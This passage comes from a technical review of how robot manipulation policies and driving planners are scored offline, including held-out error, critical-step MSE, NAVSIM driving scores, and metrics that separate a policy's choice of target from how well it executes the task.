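| ACT | −0.88 | −0.95 to −0.82 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.80 to −0.13 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.78 to −0.42 | −0.08 |
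| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.70 to +0.29 | −0.16 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed demonstrations | −0.48 | −0.76 to −0.16 | +0.11 |

The correlations in the first column are weak evidence that held-out error predicts success, even for ACT, where they look encouraging. For the second column, Cowling simulated results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it had trained on. Every observed correlation falls inside the simulated range. More demonstrations lower the error and raise success, so the two are correlated even if the error adds no information beyond the number of demonstrations.

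The ball positions help explain why the error follows the amount of data so closely. In a typical held-out recording, the green ball was 19 mm from its nearest position in the training data with 12 demonstrations, and 5 mm with 200.

The last column compares checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations that differ mainly in their random seed. None of its correlations is distinguishable from chance. But most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, and when Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the two results differed by two successes out of ten on average. With that much noise, the comparison could easily have missed a modest link between error and success.

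Held-out error predicted success less well when comparing different kinds of policy. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. ACT had the highest error, yet with 200 demonstrations it succeeded in 35 of 40 rollouts.

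The +0.90 correlation is based on only five entries, and a random ordering of five would match or exceed it one time in 24. Diffusion Policy's error also covers only the next 24 steps, while ACT's covers the next 100, and actions further ahead are harder to predict. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly, because both of their errors cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

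### Arms that never started

Nearly all of that difference comes from the failure described in the last section, in which the arm never leaves its rest position. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%.

The demonstrations started with a median idle time of 2.8 seconds. Held-out demonstrations start with the same wait, so a frozen policy, which predicts staying still, is correct during that time.

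Cutting this wait from the training data, as described in the last section, removed 17.4% of all frames and prevented most of the freezing. Diffusion Policy failed to start in 106 of 110 rollouts before the cut and in 15 of 150 afterwards. Nine of those 15 failures came from policies trained on only 12 demonstrations. The two batches of tests took place on different days, so Cowling also retrained a policy on the original demonstrations and tested it alongside the new policies. It failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts, so a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the improvement.

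Held-out error did not reflect this improvement. It was slightly higher for the policies trained on the trimmed recordings, although the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because the trimmed recordings contain different frames.

It is less clear why only some policies freeze. The number of steps a policy predicts at a time could explain why Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA froze and ACT never did, but it doesn't explain why π0.5, which predicts 50 steps, started every time. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps and SmolVLA 50, or about 1.6 seconds, so early in a typical demonstration the whole chunk they have to predict consists of staying still. ACT's chunks last 3.3 seconds, long enough to include the first movement.

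Lighting mattered too. The room was about half as bright during the main tests as during the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2, while SmolVLA barely changed (36 instead of 32). Held-out recordings made in the same light as the training data can't reveal this sensitivity.

Chance differences in training also affected how often the policy started. Four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 rollouts each, although their held-out errors differed by about 1%.

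*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* proposes a way to test for freezing without a robot. An evaluator would show the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, when the arm is still at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Cowling has not yet tried this test.

### Why denoising loss rises while the actions improve

Validation loss can also be misleading for policies that generate actions from noise. Cowling scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs of ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, regardless of the amount of data, and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Yet the error of the actions these policies produced stayed roughly level when they were trained on few demonstrations and fell when they were trained on many,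 by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA, even though an engineer would normally read such a rise in loss as severe overfitting.

Held-out error and success on the robot measure different things. To calculate the loss, the software adds a small to large amount of noise to a demonstrated chunk of actions and measures how well the network removes it. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise, and only the finished chunk matters.

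Memorisation can make a network worse at recovering a demonstrator's actions from a slightly noisy copy without making it worse at generating actions that work on the robot. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that a diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations works much like a lookup table, finding the training image closest to what the camera shows and recalling the actions paired with it. Even when shown pictures of cats and dogs, such a policy produced an action sequence from its training data. The table doesn't contain the demonstrator's exact actions for a held-out frame, so the network pulls a slightly noisy version of those actions towards different ones it remembers, which raises the loss.

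The flow-matching formula from the first section shows how large the effect can be. The network receives the blend x = tε + (1 − t)a of noise ε and the demonstrated action a, and has to predict ε − a, which is the same as (x − a)/t. If it recalls an action â from training and treats that as the answer, it predicts (x − â)/t. Its squared error is then

(â − a)² / t²

Suppose a memorising network recalls an action 1 unit away from the demonstrator's. Its squared error is 1 when the input is pure noise (t = 1), but 100 when the input is nine-tenths demonstrated action (t = 0.1). A network that had memorised nothing could divide that second input by 0.9 and have an average squared error of about 1.2, if the noise has a variance of 1. On the robot, the memorising network would produce an action 1 unit from the demonstrator's. With further training, it may recall actions that fit the scene better,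 so the error in its final action falls even as its loss rises.

In Cowling's runs, stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run after a tenth of the planned steps, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end of training. ACT doesn't have this conflict between loss and action error because its loss is already an error in the actions.

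### Where held-out error is useful

Freezing accounts for much of the disagreement between error and success. For SmolVLA, the error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18), but among rollouts in which it started, lower error correlated strongly with success (−0.81). The second correlation again covers all five amounts of data, and success in those rollouts rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200, so it may largely reflect the number of demonstrations. It does show that the error tracks the part of the task that the recordings contain.

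Two larger projects report close agreement between offline scores and performance on real robots. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a VLA on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video of people using their hands, then trained each version further on robot demonstrations of tasks such as sorting cards and unscrewing a bottle cap. With more video, the error in predicting held-out human movements fell steadily, and the average task-completion score on the robot rose from 0.30 to 0.71. *UniWAM* (2026) reports the same pattern for a world action model trained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without added human video.

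These results are consistent with Cowling's. Each project compared versions of one model trained on different amounts of data, and Cowling also found that error and success improve together in such comparisons. The results make it reasonable to use held-out error to check whether extra data is helping, but neither comparison shows that the error could pick the better of two models trained on equal amounts of data, or of two different designs.

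Held-out error can also help an engineer decide when to stop training, provided that it is measured on the finished actions. ACT came within 2% of its final error after 20% to 40% of its training. Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving at the end, so more training would probably have helped. A failed run or a faulty list of training files also tends to produce an outlier in held-out error.

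The case for stopping training when held-out error levels off has a gap, because Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot. Nobody knows whether success levelled off at the same time. An earlier simulation by Marina Barannikov gives some reason to doubt it, since ACT's success rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by 2%.

Error on the training demonstrations is not a substitute for held-out error. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so in Cowling's study the policies with the least data had the lowest training loss and the lowest success. For ACT, higher training loss went with higher success, with a rank correlation of +0.86.

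### How often the arm took the wrong ball

Across all 1,340 rollouts on the robot, including some outside the comparison with held-out error, Cowling recorded 18 in which the arm picked up the wrong ball. The arm never started in 282. In another 259, the gripper closed at least once but never around the green ball, and in 161 it got hold of the green ball and then lost it. The count of 18 may be too low because the scoring had no category for failed grabs at a red ball, and some of these could be among the 259.

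But the experiment gave the policies little chance to choose wrongly. Green was always the target. ACT and Diffusion Policy received no instruction at all, and the two VLAs received the same sentence every time, so a policy could ignore it without doing worse. Cowling's results also come from one task, one arm and one operator, who knew which policy was running, and the room was dimmer than in the demonstrations. We can't infer from these results how often robot policies pursue the wrong goal.

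A policy can have the lowest held-out error in a study and still almost never do the task, if its usual failure doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Cowling's recordings contain no frozen arms and no reaches for a red ball, because the operator always moved and always went for the green ball.

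## Offline scores that focus on decisive moments

Scoring only the steps that decide the outcome keeps routine movement from dominating the average error. *Critical Interval MSE*, by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, does this for robot arms using mean squared error (MSE). Driving researchers have gone further and replaced distance from the recorded driver's path with checks on whether the car avoids collisions, stays within the road edges and makes progress.

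### Scoring only the critical steps

Huang and colleagues call a stretch of a demonstration critical if the accuracy of the actions there strongly affects whether the task succeeds. An AI agent built on a vision-language model looks for these stretches in the video of each held-out demonstration. It scans the whole recording first, then examines frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible boundary. It receives the same instructions for every task and no worked examples.

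The instructions cover contact with an object, starting about 5 cm before the gripper touches it. They also cover careful placement or alignment, starting about 10 cm from the target, and visibly risky handling, such as when the object is fragile. They exclude long unobstructed movements, idle time and usually the retreat after an action. If the demonstrator needed several attempts, the agent marks only the last one.

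The evaluator then processes the policy's predictions as the robot's software would. Many robots request a new action chunk before finishing the old one, so they have several predictions for the same moment. *Temporal ensembling* averages them:

ā(t, i) = [â(t, i) + â(t − 1, i + 1) + … + â(t − H + 1, i + H − 1)] / H

Here â(t, i) is the action that the policy predicts at time t for i steps later, and H is the number of overlapping chunks, which was 8 in the main experiments. All the terms refer to the same moment, t + i. For robots that instead use a method that makes each new chunk agree with the one in progress, the evaluator applies that method.

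*Dynamic time warping* removes the effect of small differences in timing. Suppose the demonstrator's gripper commands over four steps are 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means closed, and the policy predicts 0, 0, 0, 1. A step-by-step comparison finds one error, so the mean squared error is 0.25. Dynamic time warping can match an action with a slightly earlier or later one, as long as it keeps both sequences in order. Here it matches the policy's third command with the demonstrator's second, and the policy's single 1 with both of the demonstrator's 1s. The error falls to zero because the policy made the same movement one step late.

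The error at time t is

e(t) = min over P of (1/|P|) × Σ ‖ā(t, p) − a(t, q)‖²

P is a way of matching the two sequences, |P| is the number of matches, and the sum runs over every match (p, q). The term a(t, q) is the demonstrator's action q steps after t, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance across all action dimensions. The evaluator uses the matching with the smallest error among those where p and q differ by at most w steps. In simulation, w = 1 worked best.

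The final score is the median of e(t) over all marked frames in the held-out demonstrations. Huang and colleagues compare it with the plain error, which is also a median of squared errors, but over every frame.

### The two bowls again

In the 200-step example, Policy A headed for the wrong bowl but had a lower mean error than Policy B, which headed for the right one. On the 20 steps where the paths diverge, A's error is 0.20 and B's is 0.04, so a score restricted to those steps correctly ranks B higher. The table shows the results for squared errors and medians, depending on which steps the agent marks.

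| Steps scored | Policy A (wrong bowl) | Policy B (right bowl) |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 20 at the fork | 0.0400 | 0.0016 |
| 20 at the grasp | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 20 at the fork, 30 at the grasp and placement | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |

B scores better than A only if the agent marks the fork and little else. The published criteria make that unlikely, because the paths to two bowls usually part in open space, well before contact. The agent is more likely to mark the grasp. By then the recorded arm is already at the right bowl, so A's error is small again. Even if the agent marked both, the fork would not affect A's median error unless about half of the marked frames were from the fork.

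The same holds for a policy that ignores the instruction. With four bowls on the table, averaging over 20 steps instead of 200 would raise its penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 bits per step, which is much easier to detect, but only if those 20 steps include the start of the reach.

An evaluator looking for wrong choices would therefore need a different criterion, such as marking the steps where the paths to the available objects diverge. The agent would then have to consider objects the demonstrator never touched. The current criteria also exclude the wait before the first movement, so the score would probably miss the arms that never started moving in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*.

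### How well the score ranks robot policies

The criteria suit Huang and colleagues' aim of predicting success rates. They tested 27 VLA checkpoints in simulation, running each one 20 times on each of 12 tasks. The checkpoints differed in architecture, amount of training data, length of training and several other respects. The rank correlation between error and success was −0.87 for error on the critical steps and −0.61 for plain error, where −1 would be a perfect ranking.

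Someone choosing a model by plain error would have picked a checkpoint that had trained on only 20% of the data and succeeded in 10.8% of rollouts. π0.5 had the lowest error on critical steps and the highest success rate in the study, 53.3%.

Plain error did worst at ranking five versions of one model trained on 20% to 100% of the data. Its ranking was almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of +0.90 with success rate, compared with −0.70 for the error on critical steps. Neither correlation is informative about the four versions with more data, because their success rates lay between 17.5% and 20%, a gap that chance could easily produce in 240 rollouts, and their errors on critical steps differed by less than 1%. The clear result is that plain error ranked the version with the least data best, although it did worst in rollouts, while the error on critical steps correctly ranked it worst.

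Where plain error already worked, there was little to gain. Both scores ranked five checkpoints from a single training run perfectly.

Most of the improvement came from marking the critical steps. Restricting plain error to those steps strengthened the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while removing dynamic time warping from the full method only weakened it from −0.87 to −0.85. The marks didn't have to be exact, since shifting them by up to 40% of their length made little difference. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came only from the smaller movements in critical intervals. Dividing the errors by action size helped slightly overall, but the resulting scores still ranked the five data versions backwards.

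They then tested the models in situations that differed from training, with matching held-out demonstrations:

| Change from training | Plain error | Error on critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the area used in training | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| New backgrounds and table textures | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Tasks left out of training | −0.36 | −0.69 |

With new backgrounds and textures, error on critical steps no longer gave a better ranking than plain error. The checkpoint with the lowest error on critical steps was still only 1.4 percentage points below the best, while the one with the lowest plain error was 12.5 points below. On the tasks left out of training, both scores selected a checkpoint 12 points below the best. Many models almost never succeeded under the new visuals or on the new tasks, so there was little difference between them to predict.

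The evidence from real robots is more limited. Huang and colleagues made eight comparisons across four tasks, such as pouring water and folding a towel. Ranking policies by their error on critical steps was more accurate than ranking them by plain error in five comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. But each comparison involved only four policies, so a random ranking would be fully correct one time in 24.

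Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*. They compared 67 offline measures with the results of trials in which a five-fingered robot hand pulled a network cable out of one socket and plugged it into another. Only five measures reliably tracked successful insertion, and only among 21 checkpoints of one kind of policy. All five describe how short and smooth the predicted path is, and they are so closely related that they are effectively one measure. Average distance from the demonstrated positions did not reliably track successful insertion.

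None of the 67 measures predicted how often the hand picked up the cable. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which recorded observations can't reproduce. They did not test the error on critical steps. But they recorded grasping and inserting as separate episodes, so their measures left out the long transfer between the two sockets. Ordinary error was still not a good predictor.

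### From distance to rules in driving

The usual offline score in driving is *displacement error*, the average distance between the positions a policy plans for the car over the next few seconds and the positions the human driver reached. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, explains that it can be easy to score well on this measure. About three-quarters of the scenes in one popular dataset are simple straight driving, and a network that received only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, matched the best displacement errors on that dataset.

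NAVSIM therefore selects scenes that require a decision. It removes scenes in which a car could do well by holding its speed and direction, and those in which even the human driver scored badly, often because of faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the score for holding speed and direction falls from 79% to 22%, while the human score rises from 91% to 95%.

They also changed the score itself. The policy receives one recorded moment and commits to a four-second plan. A simulator moves the car along this plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as open-loop evaluation, because the policy gets no feedback and the other cars don't react. The score for each scene is

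NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, set out the rules for each part:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone.
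- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would ever hit something within a second by keeping its speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the car accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply, and otherwise 1. The limit for braking, for instance, is 4.05 m/s².

The evaluator averages the results over all scenes. A plan that breaks no rule and covers 80% of the possible distance scores 11/12, or 0.92. A plan that takes one corner of the car off the road scores 0. A plan that keeps the car parked when it could safely have moved still scores 7/12, or 0.58.

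### Comparing the scores with closed-loop driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in which the policy drives 220 short routes in a simulator, among cars that react to it. For each route, Bench2Drive's *driving score* is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

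Eight driving methods had published results on both benchmarks, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For displacement error, the paper used data on seven methods under a slightly different version of the driving score. It reports a correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant, but the figures in its table give about −0.14. Either way, a method's displacement error helped very little in predicting how well it drove. The method with the lowest displacement error had the second-lowest driving score.

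Of the individual parts, progress was the best predictor:

| Part of the NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with the driving score |
|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

Collisions still matter, but all eight methods avoided them in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. Comfort scores were also almost perfect for every method. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying NC, DAC and EP ranked the methods as well as the full formula did, and so did adding DAC and EP.

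The rankings differ most on SafeDrive, a method that was third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its drop to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for slow driving, but their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than the two methods that overtook it, and the version of the driving score used in this comparison reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also did better than both methods on collisions, road edges and time to collision, so reweighting the parts of the NAVSIM score could not correct the order, and the score is missing something that matters in closed-loop driving.

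Eight methods is also a small sample. The same model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and most of the published scores come from single runs. The methods also differ in their sensors and networks.

A larger study by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, supports the main result. Across 83 planners, closed-loop scores had almost no correlation with displacement error but a correlation of 0.83 with a score much like NAVSIM's. Part of that 0.83 correlation arises because the two scores check many of the same rules.

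Cao and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.89 by adding a test of recovery. They used recorded scenes to generate camera images from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, then had each planner plan again from those positions. The score gave the most weight to the positions closest to the end of the planner's own first plan. This covers some of the situations that a policy's own mistakes create, without a full closed-loop simulation.

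Individual parts of the score can still mislead. Guo and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints from each of two versions of their driving model. Checkpoints that scored better on progress tended to drive better in closed-loop tests, but those that scored better on the two collision measures tended to drive worse. They suspect this is because cars in the offline test don't react. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting at least one score based on real recordings together with one closed-loop test.

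### Valid alternatives and unnamed targets

Unlike the NAVSIM score, which can give full marks to a plan the human driver didn't choose, the error on critical steps still measures a robot's distance from a demonstration. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can misjudge a policy that solves the task in a valid way missing from the recordings. The correlations were also weaker and less consistent for the two of the four real tasks where different people recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, so a change of demonstrator may also matter. The method is less suitable for long tasks that need planning or memory, and Huang and colleagues recommend it for comparing similar models, not for replacing rollouts.

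A large error on the critical steps doesn't show which object the policy was pursuing either, since an unusual route to the right bowl can produce the same error as a reach for the wrong one. The driving score has a similar limitation, because a car that safely takes a wrong turn loses progress, just as a slow car does.

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress towards completing the task without comparing the policy to a demonstration. The estimates are based on a sparse reward, a signal that a policy receives only rarely, typically on success. In two simulated tasks, they tracked progress more accurately than standard methods did. This approach could accept any route to the right bowl, but it needs a reward that distinguishes the right bowl from the wrong one.

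## Scoring the choice of target separately from its execution

A success rate alone doesn't show which target the policy picked. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one policy on 14 simulated household tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a carving knife on a stated side of an object such as a cutting board, and it succeeded in 7 of 24 episodes (29%). In another, it had to reach a particular food item on a countertop, such as the smallest, and it succeeded in 10 of 32 (31%). The success rates were nearly the same, but the robot put the knife down on the wrong side in only one episode, whereas it touched the wrong food item in 17.

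### Four rules for what counts as a choice

Evaluators have used different events to mark a policy's commitment to a target. INT-ACT, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues built for *From Intention to Execution*, credits the policy with the right intention if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object in any frame of the episode, whatever it does before or afterwards. The benchmark separately counts episodes in which the robot moves any object other than the one it should pick up.

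*Veo-Act* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses generated video to guide a VLA, also takes into account the order in which the robot reaches objects. The robot's hand must come within a set distance of the right object before it reaches any wrong one. If it reaches a wrong object first, the rollout fails on both instruction following and the overall task, even if the robot then does everything it was asked to do.

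Chen and colleagues score most of their reaching tasks by contact. An episode is correct if the hand touches the requested object, wrong if it touches another candidate, and undecided if it touches neither. They score placing tasks by where the robot leaves the object.

Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, in *MESA*, a simulated tabletop benchmark, wait until the robot has finished something. They define the language-following rate as

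L = S / (S + D)

S is the share of rollouts that complete the requested task. D is the share that fail it but complete another task the scene allows, such as putting a different object in the basket or the right object in a different container.

Suppose the instruction is "put the apple in the basket", and a pear is also on the table. In rollout 1, the gripper passes 3 cm above the apple without touching it, grasps the pear and puts it in the basket. Rollout 2 is the same, except that the pear slips out of the gripper on the way to the basket. In rollout 3, the gripper passes 3 cm above the pear and puts the apple in the basket. The table applies each rule to these rollouts, assuming that the distance in *Veo-Act* is also 5 cm.

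| Rule | 1: pear in basket | 2: pear dropped | 3: apple in basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| INT-ACT, intention | Right | Right | Right |
| INT-ACT, wrong object moved | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Veo-Act* | Right | Right | Wrong |
| BEHAVIOR-Spatial | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| MESA | Wrong | Not counted | Right |

INT-ACT's intention score can't distinguish these rollouts. Adding the order of events makes the scoring worse here, because passing over an object counts as reaching it. The order rule would score all three correctly if the distance that counts as reaching were under 3 cm.

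Contact works best in this example, but an accidental brush against the pear would count as a wrong choice. This is a reason to set thresholds on both contact and displacement, as *ManipScope* does.

### Approaching the only object there is

INT-ACT has 50 simulated tasks in which an arm puts one object on or in another. Fang and colleagues ran each task for 72 episodes, using three random seeds for each of 24 starting layouts. They started with four familiar tasks and then varied the objects, the wording and the clutter. The results below are for π0, a VLA that they fine-tuned on a large set of demonstrations from the same type of arm.

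| Tasks | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Four original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Added distractors | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Commonsense wording | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Commonsense wording and distractors | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that VLAs built on pretrained vision-language models usually choose the right target but often fail to complete the task, which they call the intention-action gap. The evidence for execution failures is strong, since the arm regularly reached an object and then failed to lift or place it. The 84.5% is weaker evidence that the models choose the right target, because most of the scenes contain only the object to pick up and its destination. A policy that ignored the instruction would approach the right object in those scenes too.

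The scenes with distractors are more informative, and one task lowered their average to 82.9%. In five of the six tasks, π0 approached the right object in 97% to 100% of episodes. In the sixth, the instruction asked for a box of orange juice and there was an orange nearby. The gripper came close to the juice in 1% of episodes, and the robot moved a wrong object in 78%.

Commonsense wording replaces an object's name with a description. When the instruction described the carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, π0 approached it in 88% of episodes and moved a wrong object in 3%. When Fang and colleagues added a toy rabbit to the scene, π0 approached the carrot in only 33% of episodes and moved a wrong object in 51%. When the instruction used the word "carrot" and the scene contained distractors, π0 approached the carrot every time. PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, could answer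 correctly when questioned directly about the rabbit scene, which suggests that training on robot actions had damaged this ability.

The count of wrong objects moved also has a weakness, because it can include objects the robot bumped by accident. In one task, the robot had to put a small plate on a green cube. A version of π0 without the usual pretraining on robot data approached the plate in every episode, but in 7% of them it also moved the cube, which counted as a wrong object. The arm may have knocked the cube while trying to put the plate down.

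### When the wrong choice comes first

Zhang and colleagues found the reverse pattern in scenes designed to confuse the policy. They tested π0.5 on a simulated arm with a jointed hand, 30 times with a distractor and 30 times without in each setting. When the distractor was in the wrist camera's view and the target was not, the hand reached the right object first in 11 rollouts, compared with all 30 without the distractor. With two similar objects side by side, such as a mango and a potato, the count fell from 29 to 14. Of the 25 rollouts with a distractor in which the hand reached the right object first, 22 went on to complete the task, so execution accounted for few of the failures.

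A third setting put an unrelated object along the path to the target, and only 1 rollout in 30 passed. The distractor does not explain all of these failures. π0.5 passed only 11 rollouts in 30 even with the path clear, so in many of its failures it must not have reached any object. The order rule would also fail a robot that moved harmlessly close to the distractor.

Separate scores are also useful for comparing models. Fast-WAM, a world action model, and π0.5 were trained on the same robot data, and each reached the right one of two similar objects first in 47% of rollouts. Fast-WAM never grasped an object, whereas π0.5 completed the task in 40% of rollouts. Success rate alone would suggest that Fast-WAM could not identify the target.

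### Episodes with no decision

In BEHAVIOR-Spatial, every task has several plausible targets, and a spatial relation identifies the right one. The main policy has the same basic design as π0.5. In 469 episodes with new scenes and new wording, it completed 27.9% and committed to a wrong target in 38.2%. Chen and colleagues also ran 700 episodes in layouts from the training data but changed the instruction to ask for a different target. The policy completed 10.0% of these and committed to a wrong target in 70.0%. Another version of the policy received an extra camera image with a red dot on the correct target. It still committed to a wrong target in 43.9% of the episodes with changed instructions.

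A low wrong-target rate doesn't necessarily mean good choices of target. Chen and colleagues also had language models write programs that controlled the robot through ready-made functions for seeing and moving, and tested them on the new scenes. The last column below shows wrong episodes as a share of completed and wrong episodes combined.

| Model that wrote the program | Completed | Wrong target | Wrong, as a share of the two |
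|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 23.5% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.3% | 23.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 | 33.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 8.7% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.1% | 7.2% | 59% |

The two small Qwen models have by far the lowest wrong-target rates because 83% to 87% of their episodes ended without a decision. When their programs did choose a target, they usually chose the wrong one.

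Chen and colleagues give undecided episodes partial credit through a "soft success" rate, which they use as a proxy for intention. In a reaching task, an undecided episode counts if the hand got closer to the right object than it ever got to any other candidate. This is reasonable when there are many candidates, but four of the tasks have only two. The published percentages imply that the main policy was undecided in 67 of its 126 episodes on those tasks and came closer to the right object in 37 of the 67, or 55%, where chance would give 50%. In the task with two dice, soft success was 56% and actual success 19%, but the undecided episodes split 12 to 12, so at least in that task the extra credit seems to reward luck.

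### Counting only finished tasks

MESA's ratio, L, excludes undecided episodes. A clumsy policy might complete the right task in 20% of rollouts and a wrong one in 5%, while a skilled policy completes them in 60% and 15%. Both have an L of 80%. If clumsiness affects right and wrong tasks equally, L measures only the choice of task.

Wilcox and colleagues place distractors so that every scene allows several of the tasks in their dataset, so a policy cannot infer the task from the image alone. On tasks from its training data, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of rollouts and had an L of 87.6%. On object categories absent from the training demonstrations, success fell to 26.4% and L to 44.1%. The formula for L implies that the share of rollouts that completed a wrong task rose from about 9% to about 33%. The drop in success shows that unfamiliar objects are harder, and the drop in L shows that much of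 the difficulty was in identifying which object the instruction referred to.

Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that L misses failed attempts at the right task. It also misses failed attempts at wrong tasks, including the dropped pear. Leaving out these failures biases L if the wrong object is easier or harder to handle than the right one. L can also rest on very little data. A diffusion policy trained from scratch had an L of 18.9% on the familiar tasks but succeeded in only 1.6% of rollouts, so more than nine in ten rollouts did not count toward the ratio.

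### From which object to which action

A robot can pick the right object and still ignore part of its instruction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes What-level instructions, which specify what to do ("put the carrot on the plate"), from How-level instructions, which specify how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). The paper tests How-level instructions on five VLAs, all with the same simulated arm. Two of the VLAs have designs meant to strengthen instruction following.

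In their first setting, offline correction, they collected failed episodes and had a vision-language model watch each one and write a sentence or two of advice. In a manual check, the advice matched what had gone wrong in 44 of 50 cases. They then reran every episode from the same starting state in three ways: with a new random seed and no advice, with the advice, and with the advice reversed (for example, "left" became "right"). The table gives the share of failed episodes that succeeded on the second attempt.

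| Policies | New seed, no advice | Advice | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs (390 failures) | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two designed to follow instructions (294 failures) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The first column has an advantage because the reruns with advice kept the random seed that had already led to failure. Comparing good advice with reversed advice is fairer, and that difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

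In the second setting, online intervention, another vision-language model monitored the robot and gave advice during the episode. When it intervened only after detecting a failure, average success barely changed (from 69.4% to 68.2% for the general VLAs). Giving a new instruction at every check reduced average success to 56.5% for the general VLAs, and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the two models designed to follow instructions.

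Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, because one instruction covers a whole demonstration and rarely describes the movement. They wrote a separate instruction for each segment of 43,771 demonstrations, such as which way to move next, and trained the five models further on the result. To test the effect on behaviour, they compared the robot's path under the advice with its path under the reversed advice. They counted an episode as following the advice if the path under the original advice went further in the stated direction than the other path. The retrained models followed the advice in about 84% of episodes. The original models did so in about 53%, as did copies given the same amount of extra training on ordinary instructions. Chance would give 50%.

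The success rate hardly changed. With advice, the retrained models recovered 12.1% of their failures, compared with 14.4% when they were given only a new seed. The robots had started to respond to directions they previously ignored, but an evaluator who looked only at success would have concluded that the new training data did almost nothing.

The improvement was also narrow. Park and colleagues built three further tests in which the robot needed information that only the instruction gave. It had to grasp a stated end of the carrot, put a spoon on a stated half of a towel, or approach the carrot from the side that an invisible barrier left open. Among successful episodes, the retrained models grasped the stated end 35% of the time and used the stated half 44% of the time, no better than guessing. In the barrier test, they reached and placed the carrot in 25 of 120 episodes and crossed the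 barrier in all 25. A policy that ignored the instruction should have avoided the barrier about half of the time, so the arms probably had a habitual approach that crossed it wherever it stood. The new training data mostly described directions of movement and rarely included instructions about object parts or approach sides.

### How many rollouts a wrong-choice rate needs

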